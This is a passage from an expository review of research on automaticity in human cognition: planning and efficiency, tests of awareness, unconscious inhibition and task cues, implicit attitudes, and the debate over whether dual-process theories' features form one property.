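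Brandstatter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001), in *Implementation Intentions and Efficient Action Initiation*, ran four studies to test efficiency. The first took place in a German hospital, where 41 patients who were coming off opiates agreed at ten in the morning to write a curriculum vitae by five. Half planned when, where and how they would start, and the others made a similar plan for lunch. Twelve of the 20 patients with a relevant plan handed in a curriculum vitae, and none of the 21 others did. Among those with a relevant plan, eight of the ten who still had withdrawal symptoms succeeded, compared with four of the ten whose symptoms had ended. The effect of planning is striking, but the study is a weak test of efficiency because the researchers assumed that withdrawal takes up attention. The patients in withdrawal also had more free time, since the hospital kept the others busy with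 therapy.

The other three studies measured response times. People pressed a button whenever a number appeared, but not when a letter did, and tried to be especially fast for one particular number. In one condition they made a plan to respond quickly to that number. In the other they only familiarised themselves with it, for instance by writing it down 25 times. The table gives the average advantage of the chosen number over the other numbers:

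| Participants | After making a plan | After familiarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 patients with schizophrenia | 49 ms | 24 ms |
| 20 people without schizophrenia | 36 ms | 25 ms |
| 68 students working on syllables | 34 ms | 5 ms |
| 33 students tracking a moving circle | 83 ms | 62 ms |

Patients with schizophrenia are easily distracted, so Brandstatter and colleagues treated them as people under constant mental load. The two student experiments created the load directly. In the first, students either said whatever came to mind in response to meaningless syllables, or repeated the syllables aloud and memorised them. The plan helped equally in both cases. But the students rated repeating and memorising only slightly harder than free association, 5.3 against 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, so the load may not have differed much.

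The last experiment is the best test. Students used a mouse to keep a square around a moving circle, and the numbers and letters appeared inside the circle. To make tracking harder, the researchers shrank the square, which reduced its average overlap with the circle from 97 to 82 percent. After making a plan, students had an advantage of 90 milliseconds for the chosen number during easy tracking and 80 during hard tracking, and the difference between these two advantages was not reliable. Students tracked the circle equally well with and without a plan, so the advantage did not come from neglecting it.

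Responses to the planned number were still slower during hard tracking than during easy tracking, so responding needed some attention even though the advantage remained under load. It is also difficult to tell from 33 students whether the load reduced the plan's own contribution. The plan made responses only 21 milliseconds faster than familiarisation did, so even a loss of 10 milliseconds could matter.

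A plan can also take attention away from other things. In an experiment Gollwitzer and Bargh describe, people repeated aloud what they heard in one ear while other words played in the other. Words that described the planned situation disrupted this task more for people who had made the plan than for people who had only a goal. A planned response may therefore need little attention once the situation arises, while the situation itself becomes harder to ignore.

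The effect of a plan seems to end when the person gives it up, unlike the effect of the letter detection practice in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments. In the tracking experiment, students who made a plan first and then switched to familiarisation tended to have a smaller advantage than those who started with familiarisation. Brandstatter and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had dropped the plan.

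Much more evidence concerns whether plans help people reach their goals. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests with over 8,000 participants (Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2011) and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. With an effect that large, the average person with a plan does better than about 74 percent of people without one. A later analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 for thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The effects were larger when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed their plans, so repetition seems to help even though a single decision can be enough.

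These averages are good evidence that planning works, but they do not show that planned responses are efficient. Someone who plans to take a vitamin pill after brushing their teeth may succeed because the toothbrush reminds them of the pill, but still give taking it their full attention.

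## Awareness: of the cue, of the process and of its influence

People doing the Stroop task can't stop the printed word from influencing them, but they see the word and often notice it interfering. Researchers have also looked for the opposite case, in which people carry out an intention or control a response without being aware of what triggered it. To find such a case, they have to specify what the person is supposedly unaware of and then test whether that is true.

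### What a person can be unaware of

Moors holds that being conscious of a process means being conscious of its input, its output and the transition between them. If a person is not conscious of even one of these, the process counts as unconscious. By this standard, much ordinary thinking is unconscious. For example, an adult who hears "six times seven" is aware of the question and the answer, but not of how 42 came to mind.

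People can also know that something influences them without knowing how. Participants in the Stroop task know that the word slows them down, though they can't observe how they get from letters to meaning.

| Unaware of | Example |
|---|---|
| The input | A word appears on a screen too briefly for anyone to see it |
| The transition | An answer comes to mind by steps that the person can't observe |
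| The output | Someone picks up a friend's accent during a conversation and doesn't notice the change |
| The influence | A shopper sees a familiar brand, chooses it, and puts the choice down to taste |

*Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from 32 researchers with differing views, uses separate terms for two of these cases. It calls processing unconscious when people don't consciously perceive the stimulus, and implicit when they perceive it but are unaware of its effect. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In the typical goal-priming experiment, for example, people can read the words, and the claim is that they are unaware of the words' influence.

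### Felt experience and access

The word "conscious" is ambiguous. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, planning and report. Someone absorbed in a book may notice the hum of the refrigerator only when it stops. They may have been hearing it all along without having access to the experience, or they may not have experienced it at all until they paid attention to it.

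Some theories equate consciousness with access, but according to others, people can experience more than they can report. It is hard to decide between them experimentally because the usual evidence of an experience is a report, which requires access. For experiments, Stockart and colleagues count a stimulus as consciously perceived if the person experiences the relevant content and could report it when asked, without taking a side on the theories.

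This is a sensible working rule, but it means that studies of "unawareness" mostly measure what participants can report. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, the philosopher Phillips welcomes most of the recommendations but predicts that researchers would still disagree if everyone followed them, because their disagreement is about theory.

### How researchers check

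To keep people from seeing a stimulus, researchers usually show it for a few hundredths of a second, then immediately show another pattern, called a mask, in the same place. This works better on some people than on others, so researchers also need a test of awareness, and three are in common use.

Participants can rate what they saw after each trial, for instance on a four-point scale from "I didn't see anything" to seeing it clearly. They can also take a forced-choice test, in which the experimenter tells them what to look for and they pick one of two options, guessing if necessary. Someone who sees nothing should be right half the time. Finally, the experimenter can ask them at the end whether they noticed anything unusual. This is the least sensitive of the three methods for detecting awareness of a brief flash, but it can also cover awareness of influence, since people can say what they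 think affected their behaviour.

Different tests of awareness can give different results for the same people. In one experiment in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (Tal and Mudrik, 2024), 126 participants said afterwards that they had not seen the masked words and digits. They then took a forced-choice test and rated the visibility of each stimulus. Even when they gave the lowest rating, they picked the right word 58.1 percent of the time and the right pair of digits 52.6 percent of the time. Either the stimuli guided their guesses without any experience of seeing, or the participants had glimpsed something and still reported seeing nothing.

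A large study of memory for unseen patterns has the same ambiguity. In *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (Dell'Acqua, Gambarota and Sessa, 2026), 531 people at 19 laboratories judged how a faint striped pattern had rotated after a two-second delay. When they said they had seen nothing, they were right 55 percent of the time. But people who were better at detecting the pattern also tended to remember it better. For someone with no ability to detect it, the estimated score was 52.1 percent, so less than half of the advantage over guessing remained.

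Many researchers deal with the problem by dropping everyone who scores above chance on the forced-choice test, but the scores are partly luck. Someone who sees just enough to be right 55 percent of the time still has about a one in four chance of getting no more than half of 64 trials right. The remaining group will therefore include some people who can see the stimulus a little, and they may produce an effect that looks unconscious.

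### Tests that are late, loose or about the wrong thing

The psychologists Newell and Shanks argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) that theories of decision making give far too large a role to an intelligent unconscious. Much of their case is that researchers have tested awareness badly and then taken people's failure to report something as proof that they were unaware of it.

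A test of awareness can come too late, when people have forgotten what they knew as they acted. It can be too vague, so that people leave out what they don't think is worth mentioning. It can also be about the wrong thing. For example, people might learn to pick the better of two investment funds without being able to state the formula that relates past returns to quality. They may have consciously followed a simpler rule, such as preferring the fund that did well last month, and could have said so if asked. Their inability to state the formula therefore wouldn't show that they chose unconsciously.

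The problem of late testing also comes up in research on attention. People who are busy with a task often fail to report an unexpected object in plain view. Moors recounts a dispute over whether they never saw it or saw it and forgot. One argument against forgetting is that people who forget a display usually still know that something was there, whereas these people say they saw nothing.

Several replies to Newell and Shanks accepted their advice on methods but not their general scepticism. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, called the recommendations sound and the scepticism unwarranted. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, also thought unconscious influences remained possible. Sher and Winkielman (2014) argued that, in observable terms, an unconscious influence is just a split between what people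 process and what they can report about it. They considered such splits likely given how the mind is organised, and thought Newell and Shanks understated the evidence for them. In their response, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell held to their position and noted that many other commentators supported it.

The criticism is strongest against particular studies. A poor test of awareness leaves open whether people were aware. Good tests are also easier to design for some kinds of awareness than for others. An experimenter who asks people to tell a square from a diamond knows the right answer. Scoring whether people know why they chose a brand is much harder, because the experimenter may not know the reason either.

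### Unseen signals to stop

In 2008 Simon van Gaal and colleagues tested whether people would stop for a signal they could not see. Fifteen students had to press a button as soon as a black ring appeared, unless a grey disc came just before it. The disc fitted exactly inside the ring. When the ring came 83 milliseconds after the disc, the students could see the disc and withheld most of their responses. When the ring came only 17 milliseconds after the disc, it masked the disc. Each student completed 4,200 trials over three days, 15 percent of them with a masked disc.

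The students withheld their response slightly more often after a masked disc than when there was no disc, but the difference was only just reliable. They still pressed the button on most trials with a masked disc, so the researchers also looked at how fast they responded. An unseen flash just before a target normally makes people respond faster. The disc had this effect on fifteen other students, who had learned to stop for a black cross and for whom the disc meant nothing. It did not reliably speed up the students who had learned to stop for the disc. Because the disc's effect depended on what it meant in the task, its appearance alone can't explain the result.

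The test of awareness was fairly good. After the last session, the researchers told the students about the masked discs and asked them whether each ring had followed one. They were right 51 percent of the time. The students who were better at detecting the disc stopped for it less often. If occasional glimpses had caused the stopping, these students should have stopped more often, but a correlation among only fifteen people is weak evidence.

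*Dissociating consciousness from inhibitory control* (2009) reports a similar result for the stop-signal task. In two experiments by van Gaal's group, masked stop signals occasionally stopped the response and otherwise delayed it. The delay was longer for people who were quicker to stop when they could see the signal.

These experiments show control without awareness of the input, but not without conscious goals. The students had deliberately adopted the rule of stopping for a grey disc, and the masked disc affected them because of that rule. This fits Anderson's view that people can carry out involuntarily what they have prepared for voluntarily. Moors goes further and treats the goal of stopping as unconscious in these studies. That description fits the moment when the masked disc activates the goal, but not the instruction that gave the disc its meaning. Hepler and Albarracin (2013), who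 used brain recordings to study unconscious inhibition, observed that the earlier literature suggested stopping needs both conscious thought and intention.

The effect has appeared in several further experiments, though they are not exact repetitions. Van Gaal's group followed it up with brain imaging in *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* (2010). In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, the shapes that meant "go" and "stop" changed from trial to trial, so the 24 participants could not have just learned to associate one shape with stopping. When an unseen stop shape came first, they still withheld their response to a visible stop shape more often and responded more slowly to a go shape. Researchers outside the group have also used the method, for example in *Unconscious response inhibition differences between table tennis athletes and non-athletes*. However,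 much of the support for the finding comes from small studies by the same group.

### Unseen cues that change the task

In *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex* (2007), Lau and Passingham asked whether an unseen cue could influence more than a simple response such as stopping, and affect which of two tasks a person prepares for. A square or a diamond indicated whether participants should judge the sound or the meaning of the next word. A smaller square or diamond appeared just before this cue, and it sometimes matched the cue and sometimes indicated the other task.

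When the small shape indicated the wrong task, people were slower and less accurate. This happened only when the gap between the two shapes was 83 milliseconds and participants could not tell which small shape had appeared. When the gap was 16 milliseconds, they could see the small shape better, but it had no detectable effect. Brain scans indicated more activity in areas involved in the wrong task and less in areas involved in the right one. Lau and Passingham concluded that people had begun to prepare for the wrong task and were not merely distracted.

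*What You Set Is Not What You See*, by Leonard and Chiu, reports that only twelve people took part in the scanning, and that the researchers discarded data from two participants who saw the small shape better in the condition meant to hide it. The small shape also resembled the visible cue, so a mismatch between the two could have made people slower to recognise the cue, and so slower to start the right task, without making them prepare for the wrong one.

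In *Unconscious Priming of Task-Switching Generalizes to an Untrained Task*, Manly, Fish and colleagues (2014) describe how other researchers tried to rule this out. Weibel and colleagues used letters as cues and found that with a short gap, a masked letter helped people recognise the same letter afterwards but didn't affect the task. With a longer gap, closer to Lau and Passingham's, it also affected the task. Reuss and colleagues removed the visible cue from half of the trials and let people choose between two number tasks. People chose the task that the masked letter indicated 53.9 percent of the time. But they also identified the letters correctly 53.3 percent of the time, slightly better than chance, so a few glimpses of the letters might have been enough to produce the effect.

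Zhou and Davis solved this more cleverly by first pairing each masked shape with a visible cue of a different shape, then replacing the visible cues with high and low tones. The masked shapes still affected how quickly people did the tasks, even though a masked square can't make a tone easier to recognise.

Manly and colleagues repeated this design with 33 volunteers, who identified the masked shapes correctly 50.05 percent of the time. When volunteers had to switch tasks, they were 228 milliseconds faster if the masked shape matched the new task. When the task stayed the same, they were 178 milliseconds slower with a matching shape, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Averaged over both kinds of trial, the masked shapes made no difference. In a later phase with new tasks, the advantage on switch trials was smaller and not quite statistically reliable.

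Several laboratories have found that unseen cues influence preparation for a task, and the simplest alternative explanation doesn't explain all their results. It is still uncertain how dependable the effect is, because it appears only under some conditions.

### A masked instruction to add

In a 2012 study by Ric and Muller, participants only had to say whether a character on the screen was a number or a letter. They were first shown a masked French word meaning "add" or "represent" for 30 milliseconds, then a masked pair of digits, such as 2 and 3, for 20 milliseconds. After 2 and 3, they recognised the sum, 5, as a number more quickly, but only when the masked word meant "add".

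To produce this result, people would have to read a word they couldn't see, remember it, apply it to two digits they couldn't see, and keep the answer ready for more than a second. Nobody had openly told them that they might have to add. This would be a much stronger case of unconscious control than when a masked disc activates a rule people have already adopted.

The original test of awareness was weak. As Tal and Mudrik explain, it came at the end of the experiment, so it could not show whether people had seen the stimuli on some earlier trials. It was also too hard, because people had to name the exact pair of digits out of all possible pairs, so someone who had seen one digit clearly would still usually fail. The test also covered only the digits, not the instruction.

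Tal and Mudrik repeated the study with English words, three times as many trials, and a plan that reviewers approved before data collection. In the first experiment, they adjusted the masking for each participant so that the stimuli were as strong as possible without being visible, and had participants rate visibility on every trial. They tested 269 people and kept 126, excluding the others mainly because they could detect the stimuli or had too few usable trials. The masked instruction did not change how the digits affected people.

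The ratings might have distracted participants, so the second experiment, with another 126 people, left them out and followed the original procedure more closely. There was again no effect, even though forced-choice scores in this experiment suggested that some participants had seen something. Across both experiments, with 252 people in total, the data were about eight times more probable if the effect didn't exist than if it did. The sample was large enough that an effect of the expected size would almost certainly have appeared. Moors's 2016 review cites Ric and Muller's study as evidence that unconscious goals can act on unconscious input, but the study is now weak evidence for that claim.

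This failure doesn't count directly against the experiments with stop signals and task cues. In most of those, participants had consciously learned what the cue meant, and it only had to activate something they were already prepared to do. By contrast, Ric and Muller's participants had to apply an unseen one-word instruction to unseen numbers.

### A warning about unseen advertising

People can sometimes resist an influence they don't perceive. Moors reports that Verwijmeren and colleagues (2013) found that subliminal advertising had less effect on which product people chose if they had been warned about it.

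In this case, people were aware of the goal but not of the input. Someone who knows that a hidden advertisement may be pushing them towards a brand can try to resist without knowing when it appears. The influence on people who had no warning was therefore uncontrolled but not entirely uncontrollable, like the movements of the knitter who could stop but has no wish to.

The reduction alone doesn't show whether people weakened the effect of the advertisement itself or simply avoided the brand that came to mind first. Moors cites only the original study for this result, so the evidence that people can control the influence of unseen advertising is weaker than the evidence that they can stop in response to an unseen signal.

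### Attitudes that people can predict

The reverse happened in research on attitudes, where psychologists assumed that people were unaware of something and later found that they could report it. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures with two keys. If someone is faster when pictures of one group share a key with pleasant words than when they share it with unpleasant ones, researchers infer a favourable attitude towards that group. These scores often match people's stated attitudes poorly, which many psychologists took as a sign that the test reveals unconscious attitudes.

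Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, tested the assumption more directly by asking people to predict their own results for five social groups before taking the tests. People were surprisingly accurate about which groups they would score more favourably on, even though their scores matched their stated attitudes poorly.

The two results are compatible. Someone may notice a flash of unease towards a group, consider it unjustified, and sincerely report a favourable opinion. The unease is unintentional, and the person may be unable to prevent it, but they are aware of it. Stated opinions therefore do not measure awareness of such reactions, and their weak correlation with test scores does not show that people are unaware of them.

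People might predict their scores accurately without introspection, by working them out from their age, background or opinions, much as an outsider could. Morris and Kurdi (2023) tested this and found that people could predict their scores on a much wider range of topics, far better than observers who knew only their demographic details. But accuracy varied widely between people and topics, and such inferences explained part of that accuracy. The basic finding has therefore held up, but how much direct access people have to their attitudes remains open.

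Predicting a score also requires awareness only of the process's output. A manager may correctly predict that their score will show a less favourable reaction to one group, yet not know where that reaction came from or notice when it affects whom they hire.

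## Whether the four features form one property

Someone who notices a flash of unease towards a group and can't suppress it is aware of a reaction they don't control. Such cases conflict with what Moors calls perfect coherence, the view that the features of automaticity are always all present or all absent. Other psychologists make the much weaker claim that the features usually go together, which takes different evidence to refute.

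### What one counterexample refutes

If awareness is necessary for control, people can control only the processes they are aware of. A single case of control without awareness would refute this claim, but no number of cases in which people lack both can prove it, because the next case may be an exception. Claims about sufficiency are just as easy to refute. For example, a single case of attention without awareness would refute the claim that attention is sufficient for awareness.

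Goals, attention and consciousness do not always occur together. Moors examines whether goals are necessary and sufficient for attention, attention for consciousness, and consciousness for goals. Stimuli that used to signal a reward attract attention even when they serve no current goal, so goals are not necessary for attention. Jiang and colleagues found in 2006 that pictures of nudes drew people's attention, depending on their sexual preference, even when they could not see the pictures, so attention is not sufficient for consciousness. And since unseen stop signals can delay a response, a signal can activate the goal of stopping without the person being conscious of it.

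One counterexample is enough to show that two features can occur separately, but only if it is genuine. Some people absorbed in a task can still report the gist of a scene they are not attending to, which suggests that awareness doesn't require attention. Critics reply that some attention may have reached the scene, or that forced-choice questions exaggerate what people saw. It is hard to prove that attention or awareness was absent, so much of the debate is about whether particular experiments have done so.

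Defenders of perfect coherence sometimes argue that a strict rule best explains the cases psychologists have studied. Moors replies that those cases may be unrepresentative. If experimenters use only faint, unfamiliar stimuli, attention will seem necessary for awareness, even if people could become aware of a bright or familiar stimulus without it.

### Two profiles or sixteen

Perfect coherence permits only two of the sixteen possible feature profiles, the one with all four features and the one with none. A process with any of the other fourteen is a counterexample. Knitting on purpose while following a television drama, for example, is efficient but intentional, so it has one feature of automaticity and lacks another.

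Mixed cases do not refute the claim that the features usually go together. Suppose that half of all mental processes are unintentional and half are efficient. The table shows how 100 processes would divide at three levels of correlation, where 1 means that the two features always occur together and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Correlation | Both features | Only unintentional | Only efficient | Neither | Chance that an unintentional process is efficient |
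|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

If a process is equally likely to be intentional or unintentional, and equally likely to be efficient or inefficient, the probability that an unintentional process is efficient is (1 + *r*) / 2, where *r* is the correlation between the two features. With a correlation of 0.6, learning that a process is unintentional raises the probability that it is efficient from 50 to 80 percent. With a correlation of zero, the probability stays at 50 percent.

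Even when the correlation is 0.6, 20 of the 100 processes are mixed. A psychologist who described all 20 would have refuted perfect coherence, but readers couldn't tell from these cases whether the correlation was 0.6 or zero. They would also need to know how many processes are not mixed.

Even a correlation of 0.6 between features would be a poor reason to test one and assume the other three. If every process belonged to one of two equally common types, automatic or deliberate, and each feature independently matched the type 89 percent of the time, any two features would have a correlation of about 0.6. But only about 63 percent of processes would have all four features or none, so a researcher who tested one feature and inferred the rest would be wrong about at least one of them about 37 percent of the time. If the features were unrelated, the error rate would be 87.5 percent.

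### Whether to keep the concept

If the features do not form one property, it is unclear what "automatic" refers to. Regan proposed that psychologists abandon the concept, but a word can be useful without referring to a single property. Trainers, for example, use "fit" to cover strength, speed and endurance, although they measure the three separately.

Logan kept the concept of automaticity but treated it as a matter of degree. On this view, practice makes a process more automatic, but the features change at different rates. A pianist might soon need less attention to play a scale, yet take years to stop noticing what each finger does. A partly practised process could therefore have some of the features without the others, even if all of them were changing in the same direction. Psychologists would still expect some correlation among the features, since well-practised processes would tend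 to have several of them and new ones few.

The gradual view does not cover every case. People blink at a puff of air without having practised, so Moors treats innate make-up as a separate source of automaticity. Long practice does not always bring all the features either. Logan's own typists could still stop in the middle of a word.

It can also be unclear which of two processes is more automatic. Knitting takes a skilled knitter little attention, but the knitter starts on purpose. A bus passenger reads an advertisement without intending to, but reading takes some attention. Knitting is more automatic with respect to attention and reading with respect to intention, and nothing in the concept of automaticity determines which matters more.

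### Processes that run by themselves

Bargh looked for something that all automatic processes have in common and proposed autonomy: once an autonomous process has started, it runs to the end without conscious guidance. People may start such a process on purpose or not. Bargh distinguished three types by what a process needs in order to start:

- A preconscious process needs only a stimulus. A loud bang makes someone turn their head, whatever they were doing or thinking about.
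- A postconscious process also needs a recent conscious experience. People who have just read a certain adjective, for example, are more likely to use it when they describe a stranger in an unrelated task.
- A goal-dependent process runs only in someone who has a suitable goal, as when an experienced driver changes gear before a bend.

Automaticity is conditional. Stroop interference, for example, is better classed as goal-dependent than as preconscious. The word affects people who are naming colours whether they want it to or not, but Bauer and Besner's participants showed no interference when they judged only whether red was present.

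Autonomy excludes very little as a criterion, because most steps in deliberate thinking run by themselves once started, including the step from "six times seven" to 42. A person may also be able to stop an autonomous process. A typist's keystrokes, for example, need no conscious guidance, but the typist can stop them almost at once. Bargh's three types are more informative because each is defined by the conditions under which a process runs.

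### Adding up to a threshold

Moors takes the idea of conditions further by proposing that a process needs an input of sufficient quality. For many processes, that input is a representation of a stimulus, and its quality depends on how strongly and for how long the representation is active. A bright or lasting stimulus raises the quality, and so do attention, a relevant goal, an expectation, and earlier encounters with the same stimulus. These contributions add up, so more of one can make up for a lack of another.

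On this account, there are two thresholds. A representation that passes the lower one can influence other processes without the person being conscious of it. If its quality rises further and passes the higher threshold, the person becomes conscious of it. The following numbers are invented, with a lower threshold of 10 and a higher one of 20:

| Printed word | Stimulus | Attention | Goal | Total | Result |
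|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, ignored | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | No influence |
| Faint, attended | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 | Unconscious influence |
| Bright, ignored | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | Unconscious influence |
| Bright, attended | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | Conscious |

An experimenter who used only the faint word would conclude that its influence requires close attention, but the same process would seem efficient to one who used only the bright word. The second row also shows how someone could attend to a word and still be unaware of it.

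Several experiments support the idea that these factors compensate for one another. Tzur and Frost found in 2007 that a brighter masked stimulus could have as much influence as a dimmer one with more time before the mask. Reynolds and colleagues found in 2000 that an unattended stimulus needed 50 percent more contrast to match an attended one. In a 2011 study by Risko and colleagues, inattention impaired the processing of repeated words less than that of new ones. Goals seem to contribute too, since Karremans and colleagues reported in 2006 that subliminal advertisements for a drink affected only thirsty people.

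The account would explain why some features appear to belong together. Attention improves a representation, and a better representation is more likely to become conscious, so people will usually be more aware of what they attend to, though with many exceptions.

It is less certain that a single quantity explains both influence and awareness. If it did, a stimulus should have more influence whenever people see it better. In Lau and Passingham's experiment, the small shape affected performance when people could not tell which shape it was, but had no detectable effect when they saw it better. The longer gap in the first condition may have given them more time to prepare for the wrong task. If so, time matters in a way that the quality of the representation does not capture. Moors allows for additional mechanisms. The theory also explains more about how processes start than about how people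 stop them, since the goal of stopping a process has to oppose it and not just strengthen its input.

### The dispute of 2018

Whether the features go together matters far beyond research on attention. Dual-process theories divide thinking into Type 1, which is fast and intuitive, and Type 2, which is slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction as System 1 and System 2 in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), but warned that the systems were fictitious characters and not parts of the brain.

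Psychologists have given the two types many names. Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, compared definitions of these pairs of names, partly with a language model, and concluded that they describe much the same distinction. This is evidence that theorists agree on the distinction, but they could agree on it even if few processes fit it.

In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that psychologists should abandon the division into two types. They said that nobody had ever shown that awareness, intention, efficiency and control are correlated across processes, and that there were good reasons to think the four are completely uncorrelated. They also considered the individual features incoherent, because each covers several different things. For example, someone whose choice is influenced by an unseen word is aware of the choice but not of the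 influence.

Much of their case consists of processes that mix features of both. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on the debate, describes several of them. Skilled typists do not consciously monitor their keystrokes, but they never start typing without intending to. Another example comes from a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents. Melnikoff and Bargh call this first answer uncontrollable, since no experiment had made people think of, say, 8 cents instead. They also call it intentional, because it occurs only to people trying to solve the puzzle.

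They make the same point about a study by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people wrongly judged that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily, and the resulting impression is hard to resist. But people search their memory for such words only because they intend to make the judgement.

The essay's example of an unaware but inefficient process is a task that people can master quickly with a verbal rule or slowly without being able to state one. Slow learning doesn't necessarily take much attention, so this isn't clearly a case of inefficiency in the sense used for the four features. The typing example is stronger because it shows one feature occurring without another. Together with the other dissociations, it is enough to show that the four features don't always occur together.

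Pennycook (2018) and four other dual-process theorists, including Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, replied in a letter that Melnikoff and Bargh were attacking an outdated view. They argued that a dual-process theory needs only one defining feature to separate the two types of process, and that the other features need not align with it. They also objected that Melnikoff and Bargh had criticised a whole class of theories without examining any particular one.

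Evans and Stanovich (2013) had already distinguished defining features from typical correlates, such as speed. They define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory for hypothetical thinking, which requires people to keep imagined situations separate from their beliefs about the real one. Someone who wants an apple from a tree can imagine knocking it down with a stone without believing that it has fallen. They define Type 1 processes as autonomous, by which they mean that these processes must run whenever their triggering stimulus appears.

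Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* that hardly any other dual-process theorists shared this view, and that the people who wrote the letter had not kept to it themselves. Evans and Stanovich had written in 2013 that autonomous processes "have other correlated features". De Neys, who also co-wrote the letter, had co-written a 2017 description of Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous, unconscious and independent of working memory. Melnikoff and Bargh's more fundamental objection was that the theory makes no predictions if its defining feature is not correlated with anything else.

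The quotations show that these theorists expected the features to be correlated, but not that they expected the features to always occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh were right that nobody had demonstrated even a correlation. But their list of mixed cases doesn't show that the correlation is zero, because they looked for exceptions rather than a representative sample.

A theory with one defining feature can make testable predictions, so the claim that it predicts nothing goes slightly too far. For example, if correcting "10 cents" to "5 cents" requires working memory, fewer people should manage it while remembering a string of digits. But a researcher could make the same prediction without dividing thinking into types. Calling the correction "Type 2" adds something only if we can infer further features from the label, which requires the features to be correlated.

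Evans and Stanovich's definition of autonomy may also exclude a standard example of Type 1 thinking, the answer "10 cents". If that answer occurs only to people who are trying to solve the puzzle, the words of the puzzle do not trigger it by themselves, so it is not autonomous in their sense. They could treat the person's goal as part of the trigger, but that would bring their position close to Bargh's account of goal-dependent processes.

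### Evidence since the dispute

Some later theorists have tried to explain why the features should go together. In *Dual Process Theory*, Bellini-Leite (2022) proposes that Type 1 processes share a mechanism that predicts what the senses will encounter, and that Type 2 processes share one that manipulates symbols. He accepts that strict alignment of every listed feature is unlikely, since six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations. But he thinks a theory should still require its defining features to align, because it then predicts more and is easier to refute. A shared mechanism would be a good reason to expect the features to correlate, but researchers would still need to measure whether they do.

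*Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback control* (2026) weakens the distinction. It treats the usual characteristics of Type 1 processes as tendencies with exceptions, and the processes themselves as a form of control that serves the person's goals. This account allows for the mixed cases but doesn't specify how strong the tendencies are.

No published study appears to have measured all four features in a broad sample of processes, which would be needed to settle whether they form one property. The closest is probably *Broad versus narrow bandwidth measures of experienced automaticity for physical activity* (Olson, Mama and colleagues, 2022), which analysed how 238 people described the automaticity of their own physical activity. The questionnaire was supposed to distinguish lack of intention, lack of control and efficiency, but the answers fitted two factors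 better, one combining lack of intention with lack of control and the other consisting of efficiency.

This is weak evidence about the features themselves. The study compared people rather than processes, covered only one kind of behaviour, and did not include awareness among its three features. People who say they exercise without intending to may also say they couldn't stop, but a questionnaire can't show whether they would fail to stop if they tried.

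A better study would test every process in the same four ways: whether it occurs without a goal to engage in it, whether people can stop it on request, whether a second task disrupts it, and what people can report about it. If researchers found a correlation of 0.6 in a random sample of 100 processes, the true value would probably lie between about 0.45 and 0.7, which would rule out zero. Choosing the sample would be harder, because there is no list of mental processes to draw from. Researchers could make the correlation look strong by selecting textbook examples or weak by selecting exceptions.

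### The same problem with "implicit"

Research on attitudes has a similar problem with the word "implicit". In *Implicit?*, Corneille and Hütter (2020) found three main meanings. Some psychologists call an attitude measure implicit because it is indirect: researchers infer the attitude from behaviour such as response times instead of asking about it. Others mean that the evaluation is automatic, in any sense of that word. A third group means that the evaluation comes from associations in memory rather than from beliefs that can be true or false. Corneille and Hütter also describe two mixtures, one that combines "indirect" with "automatic" and one that refers to gut feelings.

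Something can be implicit in one of these senses but not in another. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and many psychologists regard this as a prime example of implicit cognition. But researchers usually measure it by asking people what they like, so it is not implicit in the sense of "indirect". The Implicit Association Test is indirect, but Hahn's participants could predict their scores fairly well, so an indirect measure need not reveal anything people are unaware of.

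Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who helped develop the test, said in 2017 that they used "implicit" to mean "indirect", not "unconscious". They admitted that they sometimes slipped into using the word as if it meant more. Corneille and Hütter found such a slip in a 2019 review by Greenwald and Lai. In the abstract, Greenwald and Lai describe behaviour as guided by attitudes that people may be unaware of, but in the conclusion they warn readers not to take "implicit" to mean "unconscious".

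*The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* traces much of the confusion to dual-process models that bundle the four features together. A researcher who accepts the bundle can infer from an indirect measure that a process is automatic, and then that the attitude is unconscious, without testing either inference. Corneille and Hütter recommend that attitude researchers stop using "implicit" and choose more precise terms. Researchers can call an indirect measure "indirect" and report separately what participants know about their attitudes and whether they can control them.

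## Goal priming experiments and their replication

In a goal priming experiment, the experimenter activates a goal with an incidental cue, such as the words in a puzzle, and never tells participants to pursue that goal. Unlike the unseen stop signals and task cues, the cue is supposed to work on people who have not consciously prepared for it. These experiments are the main evidence that people can pursue goals without knowing it, and many have not replicated well.

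### The auto-motive model

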